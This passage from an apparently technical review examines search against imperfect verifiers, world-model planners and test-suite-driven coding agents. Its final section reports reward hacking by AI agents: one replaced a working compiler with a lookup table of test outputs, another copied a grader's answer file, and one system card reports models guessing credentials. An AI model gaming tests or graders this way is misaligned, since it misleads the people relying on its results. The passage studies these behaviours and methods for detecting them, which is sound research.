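where the total similarity adds up every pair in the set and each solution's similarity to itself, which is 1. For two identical solutions the square root is 2, and for two unrelated ones it is about 1.41. Suppose two near-copies each score 0.9 and an unrelated solution scores 0.6. With B = 0.3, the system keeps both copies, but with B = 1 it keeps one copy and the unrelated solution. B is the trust setting, and a larger B means less trust. The numbers of candidates and places still set effort. The penalty is the largest total error the set could have if the verifier's errors vary smoothly between similar solutions, with B limiting their size. In practice the method estimates B afresh from how much the scores fluctuate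 within each solution.

The experiments used two small base policies and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The accuracies below are percentages for searches with 64 candidates.

| Benchmark and base policy | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| GSM8K, Phi-3.5-mini | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
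| MATH-500, Phi-3.5-mini | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Ordinary beam search had no consistent advantage over reranking. Maximin was best in ten of the 16 comparisons and tied for best in four. Joo and Klabjan put its average gain over beam search at 17–35%, but the averages in their detailed results range from about 3% to 28%, depending on the base policy and budget. Much of that gain comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, where going from 4.4% to 8.9% correct counts as a doubling. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 points, which is far less than a doubling but still useful for a method that adds less than 1% to the running time.

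### Consulting the verifier less often

Another way to avoid fatal mistakes is to prune less often. If a solution has 12 steps and each round of pruning has a 5% chance of discarding the last viable candidate, pruning at every step keeps a viable candidate to the end 54% of the time. Pruning at every fourth step raises this to 86%.

Chen and colleagues use a granularity parameter, g, to control how often the verifier scores solutions. After each selection, the base policy adds g − 1 steps to every surviving solution without scoring, then branches into several alternatives for the next selection. The numbers of survivors and branches set the search effort, while g mainly sets trust in the verifier. Many checks seem redundant, since more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range.

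With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base policy, checking every third step reached about 88% on MATH-500, while checking every step reached 87.5% and took four times as much computation. When Chen and colleagues chose g using separate validation problems, a search with 64 solutions scored 90.1%, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N, and used about half as much computation as either.

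A weaker base policy, Llama-3.2-3B, did best on MATH-500 with a check at every step, presumably because it goes wrong sooner when nothing corrects it. Harder MATH problems also needed more frequent checks. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition with still harder problems, less frequent checks often worked better. Difficulty therefore doesn't reliably predict the best g, and a team would have to tune g on problems like its own.

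### Letting the search go back

Beam search could also tolerate mistakes if it could undo them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes the VGB algorithm, which moves back and forth along a tree of partial solutions. At each move, the weight on deleting the last step is the current partial solution's score. The weight on adding a step is the base policy's probability of writing that step, multiplied by the longer solution's score.

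Suppose a partial solution scores 0.5 and has two equally likely continuations. If both score 0.1, the weights are 0.5 for going back and 0.05 for each continuation, so the search goes back 83% of the time. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, it goes back half the time. An inflated score therefore does limited damage, because lower scores on the following steps make the search more likely to backtrack.

Small verifier errors can build up into large ones in a method that only goes forward. For example, if the letters a and b are equally good at every position but the verifier overrates any text ending in a by 10%, a forward-only sampler writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, far more than chance would produce. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB avoids this. If every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the true value and the score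 of the finished answer is exact, the distribution of its finished answers can be made as close as desired to the intended one.

The number of moves, T, sets the search effort, and raising it doesn't change that distribution. In the version for numerical rewards, the parameter β sets trust. It works like the β in a KL penalty, so a smaller value gives scores more influence. The drawback is that the search is slow. With perfectly accurate scores, it is equally likely to move backward or forward, so it wanders, and the number of moves needed grows at least with the square of the solution's length.

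The experiments were small and mostly measured how well the outputs matched the intended distribution. On a bracket-matching task, no baseline beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote Python test cases, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70 but didn't improve the mix of types. Both methods ended with an exact check, so every output in that comparison was valid. Most of the gains required extra computation, and it is still unknown whether this kind of backtracking helps with hard mathematics.

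### Random acceptance and a majority vote

Fadeeva and colleagues keep the search moving forward but make each selection partly random. The base policy proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, where V is the verifier's estimate that the step is correct and Q is a second model's estimate that the solution can still reach the right answer. If the system rejects C proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It writes N solutions independently and returns the most common final answer. N and C set the search effort, and α sets the trust in the scores.

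The main tests covered mathematics, science, common sense and logic. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base policy and verifiers about five times its size. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no verifier | 47.9 | 587 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by verifier | 59.4 | 14,791 |
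| Beam search on V | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search on V, then majority vote | 57.0 | 19,911 |
| Beam search on Q, then majority vote | 60.7 | 12,639 |
| Random acceptance, α = 1 | 59.5 | 10,138 |
| Random acceptance, α = 5 | 61.9 | 13,839 |
| Random acceptance, α = 10 | 63.1 | 15,179 |
| Random acceptance, α = 20 | 62.5 | 16,093 |

Beam search on V generated 34 times as much text as a single unguided attempt and was less accurate. In one failure, on a problem about a sequence of numbers, it kept listing more terms. Each step was correct and scored about 1.000, but none brought the proof any closer. The verifier scored these steps correctly, so the search failed because correctness was the wrong thing to maximize, not because the scores were noisy. Taking a majority vote over the same beam's finished solutions raised accuracy by 11 points, so much of the lost accuracy came from how the final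 answer was chosen.

In a smaller test on mathematics and science problems, beam search on V maintained its accuracy on MATH, the source of the verifier's training problems. On the two benchmarks the verifier was not trained on, beam search became less accurate once it used more than a few solutions and candidates per step, while random acceptance was more stable.

With accurate probabilities, α = 1 would be the natural setting, but higher values did better. This may be because the vote succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, so making good solutions more dominant helps. Fadeeva and colleagues give conflicting advice about α. They recommend 10 to 20 but also report the best results around 3 to 5 on subsets of 100 problems, and they say the best value depends on the task. The exact value may not matter much, since accuracy varied by only 1.2 points between α = 5 and α = 20.

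The cap C also limits trust, whatever α is. With C = 5, no step can become more than five times as common as it would be under the base policy. At α = 10, the system rejected all five proposals at 67% of steps, so in most cases it was choosing among five options. But the limit applies to each step, and over ten steps it multiplies to almost 10 million, which suggests how much more pressure step-by-step search can put on an evaluator than reranking does.

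Random acceptance doesn't help when the verifier consistently gives wrong answers higher scores. One question asked whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page running from "parrot" to "property". A plain majority vote gave the correct answer, yes, but the verifier gave higher scores to solutions that looked for a link between the words' meanings, and the guided search answered no.

### Spending on the verifier instead

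Extra computation can also go into checking each candidate more carefully. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes out its reasoning about every step before giving a score. They trained it on 1,000 examples of checking, with about 8,000 step labels, and compared it with conventional verifiers trained on 712,000 labels. To use more computation on a check, the system can average the scores from several independent checks or prompt the verifier to check again.

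In beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems, the smallest ThinkPRM beat the conventional verifier by about 5 points, and averaging four checks added over 5 more. The advantage came mostly from harder problems. ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, by 8 points on physics and 4.5 on programming. The physics set had only 86 questions, so 8 points is about seven questions.

Khalifa and colleagues don't report how well the same computation would have worked if spent on more candidates, which is the comparison a buyer needs. Their verifier typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check. An average unguided solution in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests took 587, so if the two models are the same size, one check takes as much computation as roughly two to nine new solutions. Chen and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They compared a verifier with 7 billion parameters, used at every second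 step, with one with 1.5 billion, used at every step. The larger verifier did worse on small budgets and better on large ones, where extra branches helped little. In another of their beam search tests, though, a large base policy with a small verifier consistently beat a small base policy with a large verifier.

Careful checking helps more than further search when the system already generates correct solutions but fails to select them. A team can test for this with a few hundred labelled problems. If 90% of them have a correct candidate but the system answers only 70% correctly, better selection could gain up to 20 points, while new candidates can add a correct solution to only the remaining 10%. If the two figures are close, the base policy is the bottleneck, and the team should generate more candidates or use a better model. In beam search, the team should also complete a sample of the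 discarded partial solutions, because the finished candidates don't include correct solutions that the verifier pruned at an early step.

A more accurate verifier also deserves more trust, so the team should tune α, B or g again after the upgrade. Averaging repeated checks reduces only random error. If ThinkPRM misreads a problem in the same way each time, four checks will agree on the wrong score, and raising trust because they agree would make the search worse.

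## Experiments: planners that use learned world models

In planning experiments, researchers can tell when a search has gone wrong by carrying out the plan in a simulator and comparing the result with the world model's prediction. Experiments on mathematics problems need an answer key for this.

Most planners in this section follow the design that *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) describes. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and a predictor estimates the latent state that would follow an action. The planner encodes an image of the goal, predicts where many action sequences would lead, and chooses the one predicted to end nearest the goal. It carries out some or all of that sequence, takes a new image and plans again. A plan's *cost* is its predicted distance from the goal, usually squared.

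This evaluator can fail because the predictor is wrong about where the actions lead or because the distance is a poor measure of progress. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall may have similar latent states even though the route between them is long.

### Extra updates for one decision

In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen tested the effect of extra search on PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a goal position. The planner starts from one plan and improves it in a series of updates. Chen used eight scenes with two related predictors each, giving 16 contexts. In each context, Chen replayed the same first ten commands and then gave the next decision 4, 8 or 12 updates. Every later decision got 8, so any difference in the outcome came from that one decision.

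The planner succeeded in 9 contexts with 4 updates, 8 contexts with 8 updates, and 7 contexts with 12 updates. No task that failed with fewer updates succeeded with more. With one predictor, increasing the updates from 4 to 8 lowered the plan's cost from 19.7 to 10.3, but the task went from succeeding to failing. With the other, the same happened when increasing the updates from 8 to 12 lowered the cost from 21.7 to 7.5.

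Both changes happened in the same scene, and extra updates made no difference to success in the other seven. The experiment therefore shows that the effect occurs, but not how often. Even if the eight scenes were a random sample, one in eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. Chen doesn't identify the cause, but lists wrong predictions, a poor distance measure and later decisions among the possibilities.

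A comparison on 16 other scenes suggests that the amount of search was not the main limit. A version of the cross-entropy method scored 73,177 plans and solved two scenes. LePlanner, a published controller whose training discourages actions unlike those in its data, scored 216 plans and solved all 16. The two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered.

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) proposes using real outcomes to choose the search budget. The method runs the same development episodes with full and reduced search, and adopts the smaller budget if performance stays within a set tolerance. The budget needed varied considerably between combinations of model and task. Chen notes a case in this work where reduced search succeeded and full search failed.

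### Better predictions, worse plans

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found that a model's accuracy one step ahead can be a poor guide to how much to trust it on long plans. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel, a small world model with 18 million parameters, for a task called TwoRoom, in which a dot has to reach a goal in an arena with two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three checkpoints (saved versions of a trained model) on the same 50 episodes. In the table, an error of 1 means that the model predicts no better than assuming nothing moves.

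| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models reached near goals more often, but the least accurate model, an early version, did best on distant goals by a wide margin. The two more accurate models tended to travel too far. With 50 steps allowed, they finished 117 and 123 units from the goal on average, farther than random actions (111 units), while the early version finished 41 units away.

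Singh tentatively suggests that a more accurate model sharpens the differences in cost between plans, which pushes the planner toward extreme actions. The cost depends only on where a plan ends, so it doesn't penalize those actions along the way. Singh didn't test this, and the number of input images could also be the cause, since the two models that overshot use the last three images and the early version uses only one. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run.

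The planner's horizon probably matters too. The planner looks 25 steps ahead, so even a good plan usually ends far from a goal that is 100 steps away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared a learned model with a perfect predictor (the simulator itself) on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. It found that a world model gives useful guidance only if its predicted sequence of states ends near the target. Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), also attributes the failures on distant goals to the planning objective rather than the predictions.

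Using a short horizon as a trust setting limits the harm from prediction errors, but it can also make every plan end so far from the goal that the distance measure no longer shows which plan is best. More search won't help then, and the planner needs intermediate goals or a better measure of progress.

### What to audit instead of prediction error

Average prediction error gives every error the same weight, including errors that can't affect a decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions. They added controlled amounts of noise to a perfect model, in either the relevant or the irrelevant numbers.

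Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with the first and 37% with the second. The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers. Deeper search did no harm when the noise was irrelevant, but it lowered the success rate when the noise was relevant. Across all 55 models in the study, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with relevant error and −0.25 with total error.

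These results partly follow from the design, because the planner never reads the irrelevant numbers. The measure also failed to predict success among the seven models the researchers trained from data. The model with the lowest relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time, while one with a relevant error 35 times higher succeeded 70% of the time. An average can hide errors on a rare event that decides the task. Another model, trained on random movements, had small average errors but had rarely seen the agent pick up the key. It didn't predict that the agent would then be carrying the key, so it predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never succeeded. An audit should therefore test such events separately.

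*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measures errors that change the ranking of plans. Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 is off by 10 on every cost but still ranks the plans correctly. A model that predicts 2.2, 1.9 and 3 is much closer on average but wrongly ranks the second plan first. Lu and colleagues shift and rescale the predicted costs to fit the true ones as well as possible, and call the remaining error the *decision-relevant residual*.

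To measure it, they froze the last set of candidates from a planner's search and carried out 128 of them in the simulator from the same starting state, so that every model faced the same choice with known outcomes. They then trained six combinations of model and task further by three methods, making 18 cases. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plans didn't always improve. In one case on PushT and another on a task with a cube, prediction error fell by 23%. Training closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and those it would make with perfect predictions on PushT, but only 8% on the cube task, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the 18 cases, the improvement in choices had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the drop in the decision-relevant residual and 0.61 with the drop in prediction error.

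Carrying out the candidates also shows which part of the evaluator causes a bad choice. If the planner would choose well given the true outcomes, the cause is the predictions. Otherwise, it is the distance measure. For the models as released, bad predictions were the more common cause in every combination Lu and colleagues tested. This doesn't contradict Singh's follow-up, because their planner's goals were much nearer.

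In *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026), a small model learns from human demonstrations of a block-pushing task, proposes a plan, and scores 256 candidates, most of them random variations on that plan. Pandya replaced the learned model with the exact simulator in the proposal and scoring stages separately. With exact scores, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of its target, and coverage improved in all 15 training runs. Exact simulation in the proposal stage made no detectable difference. For plans chosen with learned scores, the model predicted an average of 10.9 pixels of progress, but the actual average was 1.2.

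Pandya also found that an audit's result depends on which actions it tests. One version of the model learned only from demonstrations, while another also learned from simulations that added random changes to the demonstrated actions. On unseen demonstrations, their prediction errors were nearly the same. On random actions, the first model's typical error in the block's position was 14.8 pixels, compared with 7.1 for the second. Planning with the first model covered 44% of the target, compared with 78% with the second. The two models would have scored about equally in an audit on recorded human actions, because such an audit leaves out the unusual actions that a planner tries.

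### Three models or three times the search

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the errors that affect rankings. In *decision-aligned selection*, three checkpoints from separate training runs score every candidate. The planner puts their scores on a common scale, averages them, and adds a penalty where the checkpoints disagree. This triples the computation, so the fair comparison is with one checkpoint that scores three times as many candidates.

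On PushT, a single checkpoint succeeded in 89.6% of episodes with 300 candidates per round and 89.3% with 900. Using the extra computation to improve the evaluator instead, by scoring 300 candidates with three checkpoints, raised success to 92.0%, which was 2.7 points above the larger search (95% interval 0.1 to 5.3). PushT was a favourable case, since across nine comparisons planned in advance, three checkpoints beat one by only 0.5 points on average.

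Checkpoints trained by the same method shared most of their errors, and averaging can't remove shared errors. Combining checkpoints trained by different methods gave larger gains for all six pairings of model and task, though none of the six increases was statistically clear by itself.

### Is uncertainty a good trust signal?

The penalties in MOPO and similar methods lower a plan's score where the models disagree. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, argues from a navigation experiment that this measure of uncertainty fails as a risk signal. A simulated robot with a laser distance sensor crosses a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner compares 50 action sequences by their predicted final distance from the goal plus a weighted risk term. Wang tried four risk terms in 200 episodes per setting. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended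 in a collision.

| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26 | 16 | 14 |
| Time to collision | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26 | 4 | 1 |

The models' disagreement was barely correlated with danger, measured as closeness to an obstacle (0.11). Moving obstacles are easy to predict once the robot has seen them, so the models agreed near them and disagreed more in open space. The penalty on disagreement so pushed the robot out of open areas and into narrow gaps. The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the penalty's failure to help, because a difference that large between two independent sets of 200 episodes would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

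The experiment shows that uncertainty is a poor substitute for a measure of danger. It doesn't show that uncertainty penalties fail at their original purpose of stopping a planner from relying on predicted rewards that may be wrong. Apart from the risk term, nothing in Wang's planner penalizes collisions, so it can choose a path that is certain to hit an obstacle because the path ends near the goal. In MOPO, the predicted reward would normally already be lower for a crash, and the uncertainty penalty would apply on top of that. The experiment doesn't test this combination. Wang also limits the claim to tasks where the robot can't see everything and a small change in movement can cause a sudden failure, and says that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results elsewhere.

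Lu and colleagues' disagreement penalty is closer to the original purpose, but its results were mixed. On the fixed sets of candidates, averaging the three checkpoints beat a single checkpoint in 16 of 18 cases without the penalty and 12 of 18 with it. In full PushT episodes, the penalty raised success from 90.8% to 92.0%.

Wang's most useful proposal is to check a signal against real outcomes before using it. One test is how often the signal rates a state that led to a collision as riskier than one that didn't. Disagreement did so 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the trained predictor 97%. A team could test a trust penalty the same way, using errors in the plan's score as the outcome instead of collisions.

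### Requiring a plan to beat the default

A planner that ranks candidates well may still do worse than a policy that doesn't plan. In Pandya's experiment, planning covered 78.4% of the target, about the same as the 78.3% covered by a policy that imitated the demonstrations. On a door-opening task, planning succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 99% for imitation.

In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) therefore let a plan replace the learned policy's action only when the plan looks clearly better. During training, the agent makes this decision in four steps.

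1. Search for a plan by scoring 256 action sequences in each of four rounds.
2. Score the winning plan again with four fresh simulations in the world model, to counter the optimizer's curse.
3. Score the policy's own action sequence four times, and measure how much those scores vary.
4. Use the plan if its average advantage is more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's scores. Otherwise, follow the policy.

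For example, if the policy's sequence has an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the required margin is two standard deviations, the plan needs an average score above 12. The number of sequences sets the search effort, and the number of standard deviations sets trust in the evaluator, so the planner can search more without accepting a smaller margin.

In a test on 1,800 saved states, the agent continued from each state for 50 steps under different rules for accepting plans. When it always used the plan, it succeeded on 25 tasks that the policy would have failed and failed on 31 that the policy would have completed. With the acceptance rule, those numbers were 44 and 13. The rule also improved training on three difficult manipulation tasks, where the final policy's average success rate was 53%, compared with 32% when the agent accepted every plan during training.

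Fresh scores can't reveal an error that the world model makes every time, such as predicting that the gripper will hold an object it would actually drop. Even among the 10% of plans with the largest predicted advantage relative to the variation, only 42% did better than the policy.

### What small simulated tasks can show

Simulators allow experiments that are almost impossible with a physical robot. Chen could return to the same moment and change only the number of updates, and Lu and colleagues could carry out 128 plans from one state. Such experiments are good evidence that a mechanism exists, but the size of its effect may differ even in another model of the same task.

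Singh reports a test, planned in advance, in which a planner using one checkpoint reached 79% of goals in the same room and 40% of equally distant goals in the other room. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in ten million times. With Singh's corrected checkpoint, the figures were 15% and 21%. Success depended just as much on how the task was defined. With the original developers' checkpoint, the planner reached 84% of goals when each goal was a position 25 steps later in a recording. On the same 50 episodes, it reached only 8% when the goal was each recording's final target, even though it was allowed three times as many steps.

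The success rates in these studies are therefore a poor basis for choosing another system's number of updates, horizon or penalty. The audits are easier to reuse, but the most informative one, which runs many candidate plans from the same state, needs a simulator or a task that can be reset exactly. A warehouse robot can carry out only one plan from each situation, so its records can show that the chosen plan did worse than predicted, but not whether a rejected plan would have done better.

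## Measurements: coding agents working against test suites

Software is easier to audit than a robot's plans because a team can run any version of a program, including rejected ones, as often as it likes. A *coding agent* is a language model that can edit files and run commands. It writes a program, runs the tests, checks which failed, revises the code and retests it. The test suite is the evaluator, the share of tests passed is the score, and the number of revisions is one measure of search effort.

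Unlike the base policy in reranking, a coding agent receives its scores after every revision. It can often read the tests too, so it can write code that passes them without solving the task. For example, if a suite tests a sorting function on 20 lists, a program that stores the 20 sorted lists passes every test without being able to sort anything. That program would fail a second suite that uses different lists and is kept hidden from the agent.

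### The gap between two suites

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use a second suite of this kind on 30 programming tasks. The smallest task is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel, which takes about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, an average of 59 visible tests and an average of 93 held-out tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test may need both in one query. The measure is

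gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents were Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that ran several other models. Zhao and colleagues combined the agents with three search strategies in about 2,000 runs.

- *Linear* revises one program repeatedly and returns the last version.
- *Autoresearch* also revises one program, but it keeps the version with the best visible score.
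- *AIDE* builds a tree of versions and usually continues from the one with the best visible score.

All four authors work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three of them wrote the paper that introduced it. They therefore have an interest in the comparison, although the results aren't favorable to AIDE.

Most runs passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

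Size may not be the cause, either. The short tasks average 53 visible tests and the long ones 54, which is about one test per 100 lines in the short tasks and about one per 840 in the long ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of longer programs from the effect of thinner testing.

### Search steps and selection rules

Linear and Autoresearch differ mainly in whether the visible score decides which version survives, so comparing them is a rough test of a trust setting. The results were inconsistent across agents. With Codex, Autoresearch had the largest gap of the three strategies. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. One reason may be that the score still influences the code under Linear, because the agent reads the failed tests and revises the code to pass them.

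More search steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search for every agent, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew. Autoresearch's typical gap changed less during the search than the other two strategies' did.

The gap between visible and held-out scores can widen even as the software improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 100% while the held-out score rises from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. Over-optimization requires the held-out score to fall, and the gap alone can't show that.

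It did fall in one AIDE run on the C compiler task. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later it compiled the visible test programs with the system's existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The new "compiler" identified each test program and returned the stored output. AIDE selected it because its visible score was higher. The table in this section compares these two programs with two others that Zhao and colleagues describe.

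| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler from the AIDE run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table from the same run | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Database with features that don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first compiler has the smallest gap, but Claude's C Compiler is clearly the better program. A program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero. A team that uses a held-out suite as an audit should therefore look at the held-out score first, then use the gap to see how much the visible score overstated the program's performance.

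### Exploitation or lack of skill

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking. They argue that a program that really meets the specification should pass both suites, because the held-out tests add no requirements beyond the specification and the reference solution passes both. This shows that the held-out tests are fair, but not why a program fails them. An agent that honestly tries to build a database but isn't good enough will also do worse on the harder tests.

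Weaker models showed larger gaps, as we would expect if the gaps came from a lack of skill. Zhao and colleagues also say that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. In the database listed in the table, for example, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. They describe this as a natural result of working on one test at a time.

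Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000 lines of Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 valid C programs instead of SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler's 14.5-point gap on SpecBench therefore can't come from gaming those visible tests. Nearly all of the gap came from tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The suite used in development never checked this, and that flaw caused the gap, with no sign that anyone had exploited it.

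A more direct check is to show the agent tests that combine features. If the agent had the skill but lacked the incentive, the gap should shrink. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change is about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better tests help when an agent is capable but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it.

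Protecting the tests or limiting the influence of the visible score can stop a lookup table from being selected. Neither will help an agent that can't design a database, which needs a better model or a smaller task.

### Faster kernels and hidden test cases

An earlier version of the same work, reprinted with SpecBench, measured two kinds of optimization with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent speeds up a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The visible score is the speed of the kernel alone, and the held-out score is the speed of training a whole model that uses it. In 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, the agent improves a scheduling or packing program on a few visible cases, and the held-out score covers the full set.

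Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the held-out score didn't. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were hacks. On KernelBench, the gap between the visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The definition of a hack is too broad for kernels, because an honest improvement can count as one. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of the total, which random variation in the measurement can easily hide. Part of the growth in hacks over time is mechanical, because a run can't count as a hack until its visible score has improved. Still, the figures show that a long search for kernels that run faster in isolation mostly produced kernels that didn't speed up training.

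The same experiments tested *retrospection*, in which the model reviews the history of its search for signs of exploitation. Reviewing after every new best score reduced the hacking rate on KernelBench from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%. Reviewing after a random 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, but reviewing after 10% or 20% didn't. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so a team shouldn't count on self-review to replace a held-out suite.

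### Looking for exploits in the logs

Another way to separate exploitation from lack of skill is to examine what the agent did. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) logged every command and file access by 13 models from 2024 and 2025, then used fixed rules to flag exploits such as reading the grader's files, editing the scoring code or inventing the output of a skipped step. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found that 47 were correctly flagged.

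In one task, the agent had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers, which took two commands instead of about eight. The answers were correct, so they would have passed a held-out check. Held-out suites can therefore miss exploits, and they can also count honest failures as hacks.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The main difference is that R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, which can reward an exploit whenever it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports, for example, that some computer-use training tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the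 habit carried over to other tasks.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the previous step's output. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman points out that an agent can check its own work on the first four steps, while the fifth is the first graded on data the agent can't see. The jump may therefore come from the loss of feedback rather than from the length of the chain. The counts are also small. Each model ran five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five is only about five chains out of 65.

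The comparison of easy and hard versions is more convincing. The hard versions had larger inputs and tighter limits on time and memory, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The median honest solution took 23 commands on the hard versions, compared with 12 on the easy ones. The table gives exploit rates for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
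| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for models that started at zero are too small to be statistically clear individually. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models also cheated more as puzzles got harder in three puzzle games. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found the reverse in small models trained on a task with a loophole, which hacked less on the harder of two coding benchmarks. The paper attributes this to hacking also being harder on that benchmark. The hacking rate may depend on how difficult the honest solution is compared with the exploit.

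Thaman made exploits harder by protecting the grader's files, checking each step and rejecting badly formed output. This reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. These measures improve the evaluator, so the team doesn't have to cut search effort or give the test results less weight.

### Held-out tests compared with a judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in November 2025) compared held-out tests with other ways of detecting exploits. The study gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard programming-contest problems, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. It held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10 per problem.

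Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven were hacks, three were rough shortcuts that worked on most inputs, and four were honest mistakes, so failing a held-out test indicated a clear hack only half the time. The number of failures helped distinguish the honest mistakes, since each failed just one held-out test. Three shortcut solutions by Claude Code passed both the visible and held-out tests, probably because the held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

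A language model that read the problem and the final program did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged, so there may be undetected misses. They also expect judging to be harder in large codebases, where the whole program is harder to take in. That limits what the result implies for SpecBench's longer tasks.

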